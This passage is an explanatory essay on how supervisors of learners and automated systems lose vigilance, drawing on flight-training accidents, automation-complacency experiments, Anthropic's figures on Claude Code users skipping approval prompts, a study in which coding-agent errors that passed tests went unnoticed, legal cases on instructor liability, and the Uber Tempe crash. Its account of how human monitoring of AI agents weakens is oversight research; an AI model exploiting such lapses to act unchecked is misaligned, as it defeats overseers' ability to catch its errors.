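This reconstruction is plausible, but the official record doesn't confirm it. RecallCheck's *Grumman American AA-1C*, a copy of the NTSB's account, attributes the accident to the flight instructor's failure to maintain airspeed but does not establish which of the two was flying. If the instructor made the turn, the accident had nothing to do with trusting the student. If the student made it, even a fully alert instructor might not have had time to recover from a stall at 200 feet.

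Instructors also react late with people they have little reason to trust. In another fatal stall after takeoff, the NTSB blamed an instructor for failing to monitor a student pilot and for acting too late. She had told him how to do the takeoff, but investigators thought she probably didn't expect him to keep pulling back once the aircraft was airborne.

### Experiments with reliable machines

Accident investigators can't separate the effect of trust from everything else that happened on a flight, but experimenters can vary how a machine behaves and measure how closely people watch it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces concern about how people watch machines to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge argued that automating the routine part of a job leaves a person to supervise the machine but takes away the practice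 that person needs to step in when it fails. She also argued that engineers often install a machine because it makes decisions faster or better than a person, so a person can't check each decision as the machine makes it.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how the consistency of an automatic system affects how well people monitor it. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while the system monitored the engine gauges for faults. It sometimes missed a fault, which the participants then had to catch. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between higher and lower for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the consistent system were much worse than the others at catching the faults it missed. When the gauges were their only task, participants caught missed faults well with either system.

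The experiment therefore suggests that people become complacent when their partner behaves consistently and they have something else to attend to. Both conditions may have applied to the instructor in Philadelphia, whose student had been flying the same circuit repeatedly and who had other traffic to think about. The important comparison in the experiment was between constant and changing reliability, a distinction that is lost when the result is simplified, as it sometimes is, to "reliable machines make people complacent".

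In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as machines took over more of a task, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell, but they coped worse when the machine failed. This was most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. An AI agent that plans and carries out a task is well beyond that point.

In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they had looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and hadn't found it. Trained professionals working on a complex plant may stay more involved than volunteers who have just learned a simple task. If so, laboratory results could exaggerate the problem for airline captains but still be a fair guide for someone who has just started using an AI agent.

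Another objection, from the psychologist Neville Moray, is that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. A person who checks a reliable machine exactly as often as its failure rate justifies will still miss some failures.

### Ten errors instead of five hundred

Suppose an operator makes an error in 1 task out of 20, and the supervisor misses 20 percent of the errors. A better operator then takes over and makes an error in 1 task out of 1,000. The supervisor relaxes and misses 90 percent of the errors. Undetected errors still fall, from 1 percent of tasks to 0.09 percent. The last column of the table shows what happens if people give the better operator harder tasks because it has done well, and it makes an error in 1 out of 100 of them.

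| Per 10,000 tasks | First operator | Better operator | Better operator, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 400 | 1 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 9 | 90 |

The work is about 11 times safer with the better operator, even though the supervisor has become much worse at catching errors. But the supervisor now catches only one error per 10,000 tasks. Almost all the safety comes from the operator, so if the operator gets worse, the supervisor will provide little protection.

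Whether this supervisor is complacent depends on how long closer checking takes and how serious the errors are. If the supervisor went back to missing only 20 percent of errors, they would catch seven more per 10,000 tasks. At an extra minute per task, that is about 24 hours of work for each additional error caught. This would be a waste of time if the typical error were a spelling mistake, but well worth it if the error deleted a company's customer records. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor could regain the old level of attention by trying, which is doubtful when errors are so rare.

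On the harder tasks, the same extra minute would catch 70 more errors, or one for every 2.4 hours of extra checking. A supervisor who was right to check the easy tasks less closely could therefore be badly wrong to do the same with the harder ones. The number of errors that get through has also risen back to 90, compared with 100 originally.

Harder tasks often have higher stakes too. If each undetected error on them does five times as much harm, total harm is 4.5 times what it was under the first, much worse operator. Even if the better operator kept its error rate of 1 in 1,000, total harm would exceed the original level once each error did more than about 11 times as much harm. Flight training follows a similar pattern. An instructor simulates an engine failure in a twin-engine plane only after the pilot has shown he can fly something simpler.

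### Experienced users of Claude Code

People who use AI agents change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval prompts in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

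Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Similarly, a flight instructor stops commenting on every movement as a student improves but keeps watching the approach. Users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less, so the rise in interruptions is evidence for Anthropic's interpretation.

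A user who interrupts an agent may still not notice that it is about to make a dangerous error, such as deleting the wrong folder. When Anthropic grouped interruptions by reason, the largest group, at 32 percent, was users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

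The rise in interruptions may also be too small to make up for the rejections lost when users switch off prompts. Suppose a turn contains five prompts and each has an independent 3 percent chance of rejection, the overall rate in Anthropic's August figures. The user would then reject at least one prompt in about 14 percent of turns, and switching off the prompts would remove all of those interventions. The interruption rate rose by only four percentage points. The number of prompts is invented, and some rejections are surely needless, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that people are intervening more overall.

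Anthropic also suggests that some users may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The comparison has another weakness. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those few months was a very heavy user, and people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before then, which would raise the approval figures even if no individual became more trusting.

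A second set of figures looks more like the last column of the table. Among Anthropic's business customers and other outside developers, people had some involvement in 87 percent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is a good reason, but people are still less involved in the work where mistakes are harder to spot.

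The favourable interpretation holds only if experienced users watch while the agent works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that the developers they studied did little real-time monitoring. The developers' most visible form of supervision was reviewing the result afterwards. Before the agent began, they also set limits and planned the work with it. So people who skip prompts may still be supervising, but they may be checking too early or too late to stop a harmful action in progress.

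Users may also be choosing where their attention is most useful. In Anthropic's August data, users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. A plan lets the user choose the direction of the work, whereas most prompts concern routine commands. Still, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

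Researchers can't tell from usage records whether users have a better strategy or are growing complacent, because the records don't include the errors that users failed to notice. To count those errors, researchers have to know in advance where they are.

### Finding the faults in working code

Dissanayake and colleagues did this with 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each participant used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two of them. In another two, it made an error that caused the supplied tests to fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it made a silent error, writing incorrect code that passed the tests. The researchers had told all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

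Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the error in place, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the work beyond running the compulsory tests. But in 23 cases they only made general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing with ordinary charges would not expose the error. To find it, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, and see that the balance wasn't zero.

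Participants' tests produced evidence of the silent error in 35 cases, but in five of those cases they didn't realise what it meant. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors.

Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. That is weak evidence against the idea that heavy users of Claude Code have learned to judge better when to step in, since a study of 36 people could miss a modest benefit.

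The study doesn't directly test trust in a reliable operator, because two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong. With a better agent, people would have less reason to suspect errors and might catch even fewer. On the other hand, the participants faced no consequences if the code failed. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more when it mattered.

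Trust also seemed to return very quickly after a failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task on which the tests had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But the pattern fits what one regular AI user told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

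## Legal responsibility of instructors and examiners

In England, a supervisor can't usually escape legal responsibility by saying the learner was good enough to need little supervision. In February 2003, police in Bognor Regis followed a car that had passed them at speed. A learner was driving, and her partner, Darren Janman, was in the passenger seat and over the alcohol limit. He told the police he was supervising her, but that she could drive and didn't need supervision. Prosecutors charged him with being in charge of a car while over the limit, but the magistrates dismissed the case.

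In the High Court case *DPP v Janman* (2004), Lord Justice May said that anyone supervising a learner driver is normally in charge of the car, even though the learner may be in charge of it too. A supervisor who is over the alcohol limit has a defence if there was no likelihood of their driving while over it. The learner's skill is not normally enough to establish this defence, because learners must have a supervisor precisely in case somebody needs to take the wheel or another control in an emergency, and doing so can count as driving.

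The court accepted that unusual facts could lead to a different result. In a 1969 case, a man supervised his wife's driving with another passenger sitting between his knees. Just before a collision he tried to use the brake but couldn't do so effectively. The magistrates found no likelihood that he would drive, and the appeal judges let the acquittal stand, although the Lord Chief Justice said he might have decided otherwise.

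According to *Car driving test*, a British driving examiner is not legally in charge of the car and is responsible only for the conduct of the test. Police can ask a learner's supervisor to produce a driving licence. If they ask an examiner, DVSA's *Incident and legal procedures, and other non-operational matters* advises the examiner to explain that they are conducting a test and show their identity card. An examiner injured by a negligent candidate can claim damages like any other member of the public, but must tell DVSA at once if the other side alleges contributory negligence, meaning that the examiner was partly to blame for the injury. DVSA evidently doesn't assume that examiners can defeat every claim by showing that they weren't supervising the driver.

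### In command without touching the controls

American aviation law also separates instructors from examiners, but it gives the instructor more responsibility. Rotor & Wing International describes a 1977 case in which a student tried to take off downwind, hit a tree and came down in a pond beyond the runway. The FAA revoked the instructor's teaching certificate. The instructor argued that the student had been pilot in command, because the student already held a private licence and was at the controls.

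The NTSB, which investigates accidents and also hears pilots' appeals against the FAA, rejected this argument. It ruled in *Administrator v. Hamre* that the instructor is always the pilot in command of an instructional flight, whoever is handling the controls.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on that ruling in *Moeslein v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2009). David Moeslein was the instructor on a flight that twice entered restricted airspace around Washington without transmitting the right identification code. Nobody was hurt, but the flight had risked interception by military aircraft. The FAA suspended his pilot certificate for 90 days, half the maximum for two violations, and the court rejected his lost income as a reason to reduce the penalty.

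The other pilot had a private licence and 500 flying hours, according to Shackelford's *NTSB affirms rejection of ATP's claim that he was not PIC*, a law firm's account of the earlier appeal. Moeslein had more than 7,000 hours and had taught him many times, and they had not agreed who would be pilot in command. The NTSB cited all these facts before repeating that the instructor is always pilot in command, so it is unclear whether an agreement would have protected Moeslein.

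An instructor is not always the pilot in command. When an instructor gives a licensed pilot a periodic review in an airplane with a single control wheel that swings between the two seats, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the pilot handling the controls to serve as pilot in command.

By contrast, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Status and responsibilities of an examiner* makes the examiner pilot in command of a flight test only by prior arrangement with the applicant or with whoever would otherwise have that role. A student trying for a first licence can therefore be in command beside a far more experienced examiner. The regulation also suspends the usual limits on carrying passengers, which would otherwise stop the student from taking the examiner along.

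Instructors' and examiners' different legal responsibilities affect which errors they have a personal reason to correct. An examiner who sees an applicant select a wrong code can note it and leave it uncorrected if it creates no danger, but an instructor who does the same could lose a certificate. The law therefore gives instructors a lower threshold for intervening when a rule is broken than teaching alone would justify.

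### Who pays after a crash

The best-known English case about a driving lesson is *Nettleship v Weston*. According to e-lawresources' summary, Mr Nettleship agreed as a favour to teach a friend, Mrs Weston, after checking that her insurance covered passengers. During one lesson, he told her to straighten the wheel as she turned a bend, but she panicked and didn't. He grabbed the handbrake and tried to straighten the wheel himself, but was too late to stop the car mounting the pavement and hitting a lamp post. The crash broke his kneecap, and he sued her.

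In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mrs Weston, a learner driver, argued that the law should expect less of a learner and that her instructor had accepted the risk by getting into the car. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. It held that a learner owes an instructor the same standard of care that a qualified driver owes to passengers and other road users. A person who knows about a risk, or is even willing to take it, does not thereby give up the right to sue.

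Nettleship recovered only half his damages, according to a summary in *Hinkson v Holder* (Divisional Court, Barbados, 1990). He bore a share of the blame even though he had given the right instruction and used the only brake he could reach.

In the Barbados case, the instructor told his pupil that he wasn't ready for the driving test. The pupil insisted, and the instructor took the usual fee and lent him his new van, warning him not to hit it. The pupil reversed into two poles. The instructor claimed $400 for repairs and $400 for lost earnings, but the magistrate awarded him nothing because he knew that the pupil lacked the skill and had therefore accepted the risk. His appeal failed. The instructor wasn't driving or supervising during the test, so his last good chance to intervene had been to refuse to lend the van.

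Personal Injury Compensation's *Road traffic accidents and contributory negligence* (2026) describes a case in which an English High Court judge extended the basic principle of *Nettleship* after an inexperienced driver made a serious error while topping up her car's oil.

Judges can disagree widely about how much of the blame belongs to a supervisor. The High Court of Australia's *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008) concerned Jesse McNeilly, a 16-year-old with no licence or learner's permit. Paul Imbree, a friend's father, let him drive a four-wheel drive on a gravel road in the Northern Territory. McNeilly swerved round a piece of tyre instead of driving over it. Imbree yelled at him to brake, but McNeilly turned sharply back and accelerated, and the vehicle rolled over, leaving Imbree tetraplegic.

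The trial judge assessed Imbree's damages at more than 9.5 million Australian dollars and reduced them by 30 percent for his own negligence. On appeal, one judge put his share of the responsibility at half and two put it at two-thirds. His part of the loss would therefore have ranged from about $2.9 million to $6.4 million. The estimates differed partly because, under the law at the time, a learner owed a supervisor only the care expected of an inexperienced driver. The High Court abolished that rule and, like the English court, held learners to the ordinary standard.

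Three of the High Court judges also explained why supervisors have limited control over a learner's driving. Unless the car has dual controls, only the learner operates it, and instruction can't supply skill that the learner doesn't have. A supervisor who could have influenced the outcome may have been negligent in failing to do so, but one who couldn't is not at fault for that. By this reasoning, a second brake pedal gives an instructor more power to prevent a crash and therefore more potential liability if one happens.

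### When doing nothing is a crime

A supervisor who fails to act can also be an accomplice to the learner's offence. In *Rubie v Faulkner*, an English case from 1940, a learner overtook on a bend while his supervisor did nothing to stop him. The court upheld the supervisor's conviction for aiding and abetting careless driving. Mr Justice Hilbery reasoned that the law requires a supervisor because it assumes that a learner is not fully competent, so the supervisor must make up for that incompetence as far as possible and, to that extent, "participate in the driving".

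In 2010, the Court of Appeal required much more for a conviction on a more serious charge. Paul Martin, a qualified driver, was accompanying a learner who lost control on a bend and hit another car. The learner and another passenger died. A jury convicted Martin of helping the learner cause death by dangerous driving, although he said it had not occurred to him that the driving called for a warning.

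The appeal judges found the trial judge's directions inadequate and suggested better ones, which the Law Gazette's *Road traffic* reports. A jury would have to be sure that the supervisor knew the driving fell far below a competent standard, knew he had a chance to stop it, and deliberately did not, intending to assist or encourage the driver. It would also have to be sure that his presence and failure to act did encourage the dangerous driving. *Martin v Regina* adds that an over-inflated tyre, which Martin could not have known about, was a serious factor in the crash, and that the learner had been driving under the speed limit. The court quashed the convictions and ordered no retrial.

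This test doesn't cover a supervisor who fails to notice the danger. A supervisor looking at a phone doesn't know that the driving has become dangerous, so he can't deliberately pass up a chance to stop it, whereas one who watches the danger grow and does nothing might be guilty. That distinction makes sense for a crime of encouraging another person, but it would be an odd way to promote careful supervision. Civil courts can still hold an inattentive supervisor liable, because a negligence claim doesn't depend on what he knew.

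The test also protects an instructor who deliberately lets a learner get partway into a mistake to teach them, because the instructor doesn't intend to encourage dangerous driving.

The Northern Territory's traffic regulations were much stricter at the time of Imbree's accident. They made the licensed driver beside a learner liable for the learner's offences "as if the licence holder was the driver". The wording contained no exception for a supervisor who tried to prevent the offence, though a court might have found one.

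### Grabbing the wheel and making it worse

Courts have also had to judge supervisors who acted but didn't prevent the crash. The Press' *Driving Tutor Has Conviction Quashed* (1966) reports a case from Christchurch, New Zealand. Eric Theeman, a gardener, was teaching a woman who turned left out of a side road and swung onto the wrong side. Theeman grabbed the wheel to avoid an oncoming car. In the magistrate's words, he guided the car "in a zig-zag fashion" for 80 feet before the collision.

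The magistrate found Theeman blameless up to the moment he took the wheel, but convicted him of abetting careless driving because of what he did next. Mr Justice Macarthur quashed the conviction. He said Theeman had not encouraged his pupil's offence but had tried to deal with a dangerous situation she had created, and that it was unreasonable to fault him for that in an emergency.

The first decision would have discouraged supervisors from intervening, because the magistrate might have blamed only the pupil if Theeman had done nothing. The judge instead considered how little time Theeman had to act. But his ruling concerned a criminal charge, so it doesn't settle whether a supervisor who takes the wheel clumsily would have to pay for the damage.

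### How accident boards divide the fault

Accident boards look for causes rather than deciding guilt or damages, so they can name several people without working out each person's share of the blame. In the Alabama slope accident, the instructor moved the stick but never lowered the collective. US Air Force investigators found that his mistakes and the student's both caused the crash, and they found no other contributing factors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

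The same investigators described the student as "not qualified to accomplish anything unsupervised". They still faulted him for misjudging whether the helicopter was level and for becoming disoriented, ordinary errors for someone with 4.5 hours in that type of helicopter. Like the judges in *Nettleship*, they measured a beginner against what the task required, and they did not blame the instructor alone just because the student was inexperienced.

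In the Wyoming accident, the operator was a pilot with 1,500 hours. Investigators still called the instructor "ultimately responsible" for the aircraft and the mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They criticised him for saying "go around" instead of explicitly calling for a power recovery, which would have brought the engine up from idle.

Both boards criticised the instructor for intervening too little, too late or in the wrong way, and neither suggested that the instructor should have left the pilot alone. Accident files rarely include needless interventions, so instructors who read these reports will see many colleagues blamed for waiting and hardly any for interrupting a student who was about to recover.

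The findings on Asiana flight 214 look more lenient to the instructor at first. The NTSB named four probable causes and five contributing factors, and it listed his inadequate supervision fourth among the contributing factors. It follows the complexity and poor documentation of the automatic systems, the crew's nonstandard communication, and the trainee's inadequate training in visual approaches, and precedes only fatigue.

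But the instructor was also one of the flight crew, and three of the four probable causes are failures by the whole crew: the mismanaged descent, the poor monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. The trainee alone is responsible for the fourth, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control. The NTSB treated the instructor's failures as a monitoring pilot as part of the cause and his failure as a teacher as a contributing factor, so the phrase "inadequate supervision" alone understates his part.

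### How blame could move the threshold

Blame gives supervisors costs of their own, which can be added to the earlier threshold of *C*/*H*, the cost of stepping in divided by the harm from failing to. Let *A* be the supervisor's expected penalty if he does nothing and harm follows, and *B* the expected penalty for each intervention, such as a complaint from the student. A supervisor who counts these as well will act when the chance *p* that the operator won't recover satisfies

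*p* > (*C* + *B*)/(*H* + *A*).

With *C* at 1 and *H* at 200 as before, the threshold is 0.5 percent. Adding a penalty of 200 for inaction halves it to 0.25 percent, so the supervisor will step in sooner and more often. Adding a penalty of 1 for interference instead doubles it to 1 percent. With both penalties, the threshold is 2/400, or 0.5 percent again.

Blame doesn't distort a supervisor's judgement as long as it is proportionate to the actual harm from intervening too late or too early. It usually isn't, since a crash leads to an investigation and perhaps a lawsuit, while taking over a landing unnecessarily leads at most to an annoyed student. This imbalance is likely to make flight instructors step in too early. That may be useful if they would otherwise trust their students too much, but students also lose practice.

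Penalties for a failed rescue, by contrast, give a supervisor who expects them a reason to act early, when a rescue is more likely to work, but also a reason not to act at all once he has missed that chance. Theeman's first conviction would have had this effect, but the appeal removed it.

None of these judgments or accident reports measures whether fear of blame affects when instructors or examiners step in. The formula can predict the direction of any such effect but not its size.

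British driving examiners seem to have faced little legal risk from not intervening. DSA (2012) counted 1,679 accidents that damaged the test car between 2008/9 and January 2012. Since October 2007, nobody had won a legal claim against the agency for damage that an examiner had not intervened to prevent. Yet by 2022, examiners were physically intervening in one test in eight. The periods don't match, and the claims figure may leave out settlements, but it seems unlikely that examiners brake mainly to avoid being sued. A collision could injure them too, which gives them another reason to brake.

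A simulator experiment could test the effect of blame. Researchers could tell some instructors that they would have to justify every intervention, and others that they would have to justify every collision. Both groups would supervise the same recorded drive, and the researchers would compare when they pressed the brake. A cheaper start could be to study the British agency's accident files, which record whether the examiner took preventive action. When a member of the public asked for the totals in 2012, the agency refused because going through the files would take about 91.5 hours.

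## Blame when the supervised operator is a machine

When a lesson ends in an accident, a court can divide the blame between the instructor and the student. A machine can't pay damages or go to prison, so when an automated car or an AI agent does harm, the blame has to fall on its supervisor or a company. After an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the safety driver was convicted of a crime, but Uber was not.

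### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 that evening, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car was approaching at about 44 miles an hour, with only a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, inside. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

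The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before labelling her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object, either stationary or travelling along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing there.

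The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the safety driver time to take over, but nothing told the driver that it had begun. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the software planned a gentle slowdown. The software was not designed to brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer prevent.

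Uber had in effect set a high threshold for the machine to intervene and left the remaining emergencies to Vasquez. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her path, and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

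A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking down towards the centre console about six seconds before impact and looking up about one second before. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the drive. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports her lawyers' explanation that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone on her knee, so even by their account she wasn't watching the road.

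The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The car came out of a curve 243 feet from the impact, with a clear view under streetlights. At its speed, it needed about 70 feet to stop, which gives a recovery margin of about 2.6 seconds, compared with less than two seconds for the driving instructor behind the queue of cars.

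### Who was watching the safety driver

Uber's safety drivers originally worked in pairs, one watching the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB thought this removed a second person who could spot hazards and whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention.

Uber had a camera pointing at each driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. These checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The company knew that drivers used their phones and could find out which ones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in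 control, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance at the end of 2017.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency. The agency also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

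The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency. After dozens of uneventful trips, she may well have come to believe that looking away was safe. But the show was already streaming when the car reached the public road, so her attention didn't simply fade over a long stretch of monitoring.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that alerts the driver, and reports to a supervisor, when the driver looks away for several seconds.

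### One conviction

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. Polk (2019), the attorney for that county, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She left the local office to decide whether to charge Vasquez and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019).

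Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. In fact, Uber had also given her the job of recording events. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

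Arizona prosecutors treated Vasquez's failure to watch as an offence of her own. Unlike Paul Martin, she had no learner whose crime she could have assisted.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the human nearest to it can take the blame despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and it can happen without anyone planning it.

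One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a valve stuck open and the water drained away. The operators had no direct display of the water level in the reactor and had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. They therefore thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Managers had known about the blockages for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper attributed it mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

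Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Elish points out that under certification rules an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot can't cope in that time, only the pilot is considered to have failed.

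She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technician had no way of knowing about the fault, and the public heard about it nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer. Operators may be most exposed to blame when an accident makes the news immediately and the public can see that they could have done something.

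The idea only partly fits Vasquez. She had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time, so she had more control than most people in a crumple zone. But she had no say in the decisions that made a lapse more likely and more dangerous, such as removing the second driver and disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The NTSB gave those decisions close attention, which shows that official investigators sometimes look beyond the person closest to the crash.

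Elish describes how people perceive blame, not how courts assign liability. Her cases are too few to show how common the pattern is.

### When both drivers fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested these perceptions in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, using 786 people recruited online in the United States. Each read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver, who was supposed to watch the main driver and correct any mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, the backup driver does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it, and the researchers combined the two ratings into one score per driver. The two drivers' scores didn't have to add up to 100.

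| Main driver and backup driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for backup driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

A machine received 10 to 15 points less blame for the same mistake when its partner was human than when its partner was another machine. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the difference. The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient with the makers of faulty cars.

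Human backup drivers received almost the same blame score whether they supervised a human (74.0) or a machine (72.7). The machine was blamed less than a human driver, but the supervisor wasn't blamed more to make up for it, so the total fell from about 148 points for two humans to 130 for a machine and its human supervisor. This supports Elish's claim that the technology is partly protected from blame, but not the claim that the human takes on that blame instead.

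The supervisor's 72.7 points are 56 percent of the total when the main driver is a machine, compared with 50 percent when both drivers are human. If jurors felt as these participants did, a court that divides fault into percentages could make the supervisor of a machine pay a larger share of the damages, even if the jurors blamed that supervisor no more than they would blame the supervisor of a human.

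In another story, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup driver swerves into a pedestrian. A human backup driver who overrode a machine this way received a blame score of 86.9, well above the 72.7 for doing nothing. Supervisors who expect such judgments have some reason to hesitate before intervening. But the intervention in this story kills someone, and most needless interventions only waste a little time.

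It is uncertain how much less people blame the machine than the human. The published version of this research, Awad and Levine (2020), reports five studies. In all five, people blamed the human more than the machine after a missed intervention. The gap was about 17 points in the first two studies but only 2.6 in the last, which had 2,000 participants, far more than any of the others. A gap that small would probably not change many verdicts.

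*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found, by contrast, that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. It compared a machine's mistake with a human driver's, whereas the earlier experiments compared two partners in the same car. People may judge machines harshly in general, but less harshly when a human was there to stop them.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, told 250 people about a car that drives well for a long time and then suddenly asks its driver to take over, which the driver fails to do. On a 100-point scale, participants held the driver roughly 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but didn't blame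 that driver any less for it. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to use the car's entertainment system.

Beckers and colleagues argue that people should be held less responsible when they are less able to respond. This is persuasive for daydreaming, which even experienced airline pilots do while monitoring. It is less persuasive for a driver who decides to read the news, because that decision is why they can't respond. By the last second Vasquez couldn't have avoided Herzberg, but she could have been watching the road for the five seconds before that.

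### Dividing the fault after a crash, or before it

In 2019, a Florida driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision, dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and one-third on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in early 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

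The jury assigned the human twice as much fault as the manufacturer, as one might expect from the experiments. But the driver also had his foot on the accelerator, so he and the machine hadn't simply made the same mistake. The punitive damages also give little reason to think jurors will be lenient with manufacturers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility. It cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

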